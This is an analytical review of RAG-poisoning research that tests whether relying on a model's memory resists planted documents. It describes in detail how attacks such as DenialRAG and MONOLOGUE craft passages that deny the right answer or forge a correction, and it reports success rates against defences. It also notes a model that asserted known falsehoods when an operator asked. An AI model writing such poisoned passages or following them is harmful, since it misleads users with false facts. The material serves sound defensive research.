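- **The set-up and its cost**, including the model, the retriever, the size of the corpus and the extra time per question.
- **The margin of error.** *TriShieldRAG*'s pilot runs with ten questions gave success rates from 40 to 70% on identical inputs. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 50% still has a margin of about 10 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences that papers use to rank defences.

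## The argument for relying on memory, premise by premise

The case for training or steering a model to fall back on what it already knows rests on four premises:

1. The model knows the right answer.
2. It can still give that answer when the prompt contains hostile text.
3. It can tell when its memory is a better source than the documents.
4. An attacker cannot write text that defeats this judgment.

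If all four premises are true, reinforcing the model's memory protects its answers with few drawbacks. But all four must hold for whichever question the attacker chooses.

### How much current models know

Models remember far more than they did a year ago. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, found that even the best ones gave right answers to its difficult factual questions only slightly more often than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly on the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a similar rise on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

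However, people mostly add retrieval for questions that a model can't answer from memory, often about private, rare or recent facts. Documents help a lot even on short public facts, where memory is much stronger. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that models score almost perfectly on its test of such facts once they can use tools.

The handbook's carry-over rule is private, so general knowledge doesn't include it. For rare facts, some evidence comes from *LLMPEDIA*, in which Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims and could not settle 30.5%. The unsettled claims may be true but obscure, or plausible but invented. Either way, few other pages would compete with a planted page on one of these subjects.

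In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after mid-February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching (23.3%). When it could search, 91.8% of the answers it gave were correct.

A defender of the argument can reply that memory doesn't have to cover everything. False answers about medicines or the law can do serious harm, and models know a lot about both, so protecting those answers would be worthwhile even if the holiday question stayed exposed. This seems right, but memory doesn't help when an attacker wants to promote a small company or smear a local candidate, because models haven't learned about those subjects. The BBC reporter's hot dog article succeeded on a subject of this kind. A benchmark of general knowledge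 can't show what share of a particular RAG system's questions the model could answer without retrieval, so an operator would have to measure that on the system's own questions.

### Giving the answer with hostile text in view

Knowing an answer doesn't help a model that abandons it as soon as a document contradicts it. Training can prevent much of this. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, Knowledgeable-R1 kept about 90% of the multi-hop answers that the untrained model had known.

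Firm knowledge also seems to help without special training. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave models contradictory sources in different languages. In one comparison, GPT-4o mini chose the right answer 66.0% of the time when its memory was right in both languages, and 50.1% of the time when it was right in neither.

But a model can know nearly all the answers and still lose most of them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose official answers had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They gave models a document supporting the old answer, based on a genuine official source. Their poisoning rate counts only questions that the model could answer without documents:

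$$P = \frac{\text{known answers that the outdated document overturned}}{\text{questions answered correctly without documents}}$$

A high rate therefore can't come from ignorance. GPT-5.5 answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly without retrieval, depending on the subject. A single outdated document per question then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Nobody wrote these documents to deceive, so an attacker might overturn even more.

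Much of this may be deference to the document rather than an inability to answer correctly. With only the outdated document in the prompt, a Llama model failed to give 30% of the correct answers it could give from memory, and a Qwen model failed to give 37%. When the prompt also told them to follow the document, those figures rose to 66% and 75%. Telling a model to use its own knowledge can have the opposite effect, as Jeripity Venkata found with three commercial models.

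So the premise looks sound as a claim about what a model can do. But an operator can't simply tell a RAG system to use its own knowledge, because then retrieval would be pointless. The model has to determine when to rely on its own knowledge rather than the retrieved documents.

### Knowing when to trust memory

This takes two separate judgments. The model has to know whether it ever learned the answer, and whether the answer has changed since.

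A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67, with 79% of answers right, implies that about 12% were wrong and about 9% were refusals or partial answers, so its hallucination rate was more than 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has a rate of only 4%. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, so even a model with little knowledge can usually avoid giving a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

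Newer versions aren't always better at this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

A model's confidence when it answers without documents may also be a poor predictor of its confidence when it has them. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering models were poorly calibrated when the retrieved passages disagreed. An attacker who plants a page among genuine ones creates this kind of disagreement.

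One group of researchers draws the opposite conclusion and tries to remove the memory. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from the start on anonymised text, so that they learn language but few facts. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, one model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9%, compared with 34.7% for an ordinary version. When answering from supplied text, the knowledgeless models were better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.1 points, down from 12.8. A model like this would have little to fall back on if someone poisoned the text, but it would also be less likely to override a correct handbook page with a half-remembered rule from somewhere else.

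Good calibration on old questions doesn't solve the problem of changed facts either, because a model can be rightly confident about something that was true when it was trained. Jeripity Venkata attributes resistance to contradicting text partly to how often the fact appeared in the model's training data, but that frequency is weak evidence of whether the fact still holds. For example, a film's director and a country's prime minister may appear equally often in the training data, but only the prime minister will change.

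Ahmed and colleagues tested this judgment with 50 of their reversals. They gave a model the same historical document twice, changing only the date for which it was supposed to answer. The document's advice still applied on the first date, but an authority had replaced it by the second, so the correct answer changed. Changing the date alone made little difference to the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly on all 50 questions. Llama 3.1 70B switched on 47 when this information was in a sentence and on all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved much less.

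Large models can therefore apply a rule about when a document is valid, but they rarely work out the rule themselves. An operator who keeps accurate dates can do part of this work before the model sees any documents. Ahmed and colleagues lowered their poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points with a reranker that accounted for how recent each document was and whether another had replaced it.

### What misplaced trust in memory costs

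If training makes a model rely more on its memory, it will reject more true updates as well as more false claims. For example, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, in a prompt dated 8 August 2026, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and confirmed that he was, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March.

Not all such errors come from memory. In the PayPal case, the user's question contained the outdated claim, and Luna cited an old article on PayPal's own site. Often the model hadn't read the right page. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the page was in the prompt. But Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in the prompt, compared with 16 when it had to find the page.

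Walters and colleagues also looked inside three open models as they named a footballer's current club. The prompt gave the old club in a list of facts and then supplied the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, the new club ranked higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the last few layers. Because the old club was also in the prompt, this result doesn't isolate the effect of memory, but it does show that a correct document can influence a model and still be overridden at a late stage.

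A reader may not notice when a model gives an answer from memory that contradicts the page it cites, because the citation makes the answer look better supported than it is. When models gave an outdated answer and cited a source, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers.

A rough calculation shows when reinforcing memory is worth this cost. Let *a* be the share of questions on which a planted page contradicts something the model correctly remembers, and *u* the share on which a genuine page updates something it remembers. Suppose the training makes the model resist an extra share *r* of the planted pages and wrongly reject an extra share *s* of the genuine updates. It then prevents more errors than it causes if

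$$a\,r > u\,s$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions, planted pages affect 20 and genuine updates affect 200. If the training corrects an extra 40% of the answers under attack, the model gains 8 correct answers. If the training also makes it reject an extra 5% of the updates, it loses 10. Updates probably outnumber attacks in most systems, so even a small rise in wrongly rejected updates can cancel a large gain in resistance.

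A defender could fairly object that some errors are worse than others. An attacker chooses questions where a false answer is useful to them, and may choose ones where it is dangerous, whereas many outdated answers are harmless. Operators could also keep *s* low by reinforcing memory only for facts that don't change, such as who wrote a novel. The published ConFiQA results for Knowledgeable-R1 don't give *s*, because they cover true and false contexts but don't separately report cases where a true context updates something the model had learned.

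### A passage that explains away the right answer

The last premise is about what an attacker can write. According to Zhurekbay and colleagues, earlier attacks that plant a single passage tended to avoid the right answer or address it only indirectly, probably to avoid prompting the model to recall it. Their own attack, DenialRAG (August 2026), names the right answer explicitly.

The attacker knows the question and the right answer, and plants one passage of at most 100 words. The passage states a false answer, repeats the names and details from the question, names the right answer and gives a reason to reject it, and ends by appealing to an official record. For example, season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, but the planted passage gives 24 and claims that earlier counts treated a two-part finale as one episode. The model doesn't have to resolve the conflict between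 the passage and its memory, because the passage already supplies a resolution.

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four other attacks that each plant one document. They used eight models and 100 questions from each of three datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO). The retriever returned five passages. The table gives attack success rates without a defence, averaged over the datasets.

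| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Injected command | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
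| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

No attack is strongest on every model. The strongest attack is DenialRAG on Mistral 7B, the injected command on GPT-5.2, and CorruptRAG on GPT-5.5. Newer models do not always resist better, since all five attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4o.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested which parts of the passage mattered by removing or changing them one at a time and running four of the models again. Removing the denial had the largest effect, lowering the attack's average success rate by about 17 points, from 75% to 58%. Moving the denial to the last sentence lowered the rate by 12 points, and keeping the denial but not naming the right answer lowered it by 9. A single sentence of denial worked almost as well as the full explanation, lowering the rate by 5 points.

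Adding genuine passages barely weakened the attack. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, it succeeded 86% of the time when the planted passage was the only one in the prompt and 83% when 19 genuine passages accompanied it.

These figures need some caution, partly because they rest on string matching, which would count "23, although one source gives 24" as a success and, taken strictly, would find "24" inside "2024". This may favour DenialRAG, because a passage that contains both answers makes a reply that mentions both more likely. The researchers also kept only questions that the system had answered correctly with clean documents, but did not check whether the models knew the answers without documents. Some of the successes may therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than a passage overriding what the model knew.

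### Whether memory-based defences stop it

Zhurekbay and colleagues then ran five defences on six of the models. The table shows DenialRAG's success rate on Natural Questions.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrased question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 18% | 52% |
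| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 8% | 62% |

Astute RAG, which has the model compare the passages with its own memory, provides the best support for relying on memory, but also the clearest evidence that the benefit depends on the model. On GPT-5.2, it cut the attack success rate from 69% to 8%, and none of the five attacks succeeded more than 12% of the time on any of the three datasets. On Mistral 7B, the rate fell only from 89% to 77%, and on DeepSeek V4 Flash it didn't fall at all.

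The size or age of the model doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5 mini resisted well when prompted to be sceptical with InstructRAG but poorly with Astute RAG, so it probably had much of the knowledge it needed but didn't use it in the comparison. An operator can't assume that a memory-based defence that works with one model will work with another, even from the same company.

RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, gave much more even results, with attack success rates of 8 to 18% on Natural Questions. It was weaker on HotpotQA, where the facts are spread over several passages, with rates of 10 to 42%. On that dataset, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 8% of the time with Astute RAG and 37% with RobustRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues report only attack success rates for the defences, so some of the low figures may come from systems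 that declined to answer.

Even GPT-5.2's result doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the prompt also contained up to four genuine passages that Astute RAG could compare with the planted one. And the attacker had not designed any of the planted texts to beat Astute RAG.

### Conceding the old answer before replacing it

MONOLOGUE, an attack from October 2026, avoids contradicting the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, start from the idea that models resist a flat contradiction but accept that an authority has corrected its records. Their planted document says the old answer was the established one, then describes a later correction that replaced it. In the *Chicago Fire* example, it would say the count stood at 23 and cite a newer production record that gives 24.

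The attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it relies on, then writes the document using small models on the attacker's own computer. The attacker tests each draft on a stand-in model, revises any that fail to sway its answer, and adds only the finished document to the corpus.

Unlike ToxicRAG, which gives a similar account of changed knowledge, Zhao and colleagues tested on the full collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. In the main tests, the planted document still reached the top five passages for at least 97% of the questions. A language-model judge counted a success only if the reply endorsed the false answer, and a manual check of 150 verdicts found 98% correct. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B.

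| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 40% |
| InstructRAG | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Paraphrased passages | 63% | 77% | 39% |
| A version of RobustRAG | 43% | 39% | 20% |
| Astute RAG | 30% | 46% | 21% |

Astute RAG helps a good deal here, even on a small model, though it doesn't stop the attack. It cut MONOLOGUE's success rate on Natural Questions from 82% to 30%. CorruptRAG, which presents the right answer as outdated, did better than MONOLOGUE in some settings. It succeeded on 60% of the questions in MS MARCO without a defence, and on 35% of those in Natural Questions under Astute RAG.

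Zhao and colleagues report much worse results for RobustRAG than Zhurekbay and colleagues do. Against CorruptRAG, with the same model and dataset, one paper reports 18% and the other 48%. This may be partly because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system got right, which are more likely to have several genuine passages to outvote the planted one. Zhao and colleagues used all 100 questions, of which their clean system answered 66 correctly.

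Their experiments also help check the claim about denial under stricter scoring. On Natural Questions, a plain false statement succeeded 55% of the time, and one that also denied the right answer 64%. When both included an invented reason for the change, the rates were 60% and 73%. So denial seems to persuade models, not merely get them to mention the false answer, although the effect was somewhat smaller than the 17 points found with string matching. Conceding the old answer succeeded 82% of the time, but its 9-point lead over denial with an invented reason was not statistically significant, and neither was the benefit of the six preliminary questions.

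### Why a forged update is so hard to reject

CorruptRAG's success on GPT-5.5 points to the main weakness in the argument. A model that firmly remembers 23 episodes can check a claim that this answer was never right, because the claim conflicts with its memory. A claim that the answer has changed doesn't conflict in the same way, since the model would remember the old answer whether the update was real or forged. Zhurekbay and colleagues offer much the same explanation for why DenialRAG lost 30 points between their cheaper and more advanced models, while CorruptRAG lost only 12.

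The ability that helps with genuine updates may even make this worse. The large models Ahmed and colleagues tested almost always switched answers when the prompt stated that the old advice no longer applied. Those statements were true, but an attacker can write a false one that looks the same, and nothing in the model's memory would show that it is false.

This puts the last two premises in tension. A model that readily accepts updates is exposed to forged ones, but making it resist them may lead it to refuse real updates too. GPT-5.2 with Astute RAG cut CorruptRAG's success rate to between 4 and 8%, but the test contained no genuine updates. A much more informative test would give the same system a mixture of real and forged updates in the same style and count the errors of both kinds. Ahmed and colleagues found that open models without any defence followed up-to-date documents in 97 to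 100% of trials, which gives some idea of how much a defence could lose by rejecting real updates.

The argument is stronger for facts that can't change. No later event could alter who won the 1998 World Cup, so a model could reasonably require very strong evidence before giving up a confident answer. Attackers can still claim that historians have found a mistake in the records, as MONOLOGUE does, but real corrections of this kind are rare, and a model could learn to give such claims little weight. For facts that can change, the model needs information from outside the text. Zhao and colleagues suggest requiring several sources before overturning a fact the model has learned, and using digital signatures to prove where a document came from. For the handbook question, either would help much more than a better memory.

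Neither paper tested its attacks on a model trained like Knowledgeable-R1, and none of the attacks was designed against one. Training might make a model more resistant to DenialRAG than a prompt does, but a model trained on swapped names may not have learned to doubt a fluent account of a correction. So there is little reason yet to believe that the fourth premise holds for a trained model when the attacker knows about the training.

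### Commands and harmful requests

The whole argument concerns false facts, so anyone who extends it to planted instructions or jailbreaks needs separate evidence.

There is some evidence that comparing documents with memory can weaken a command as well as a claim, provided that the command is to give an answer the model knows to be wrong. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, adding Astute RAG cut the success rate of an injected command from 92% to 9% with GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 84% to 60% with GPT-5 mini. Zhao and colleagues, who used a different version of the attack and stricter scoring, saw a fall from 49% to 29% with Llama 3.1 8B.

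These results come from changing the prompt, not from training on false facts. They also don't cover commands such as one to send a file, where the model has no remembered answer to compare. And a model that knows a fact may still state the opposite when told to. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it went along with system prompts asking it to assert things it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, although those instructions came from the operator's side and not from a document.

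For jailbreaks, the available evidence points slightly the other way. Nawal and colleagues' tests suggested that the harmful details often come from the model's own memory. Rewarding a model for recalling facts despite what its documents contain gives it no new reason to refuse, and could conceivably make matters worse if the model became more likely to answer from memory whatever the question. To find out, a developer would have to run the same harmful requests, with the same retrieved pages, on a model before and after the training.
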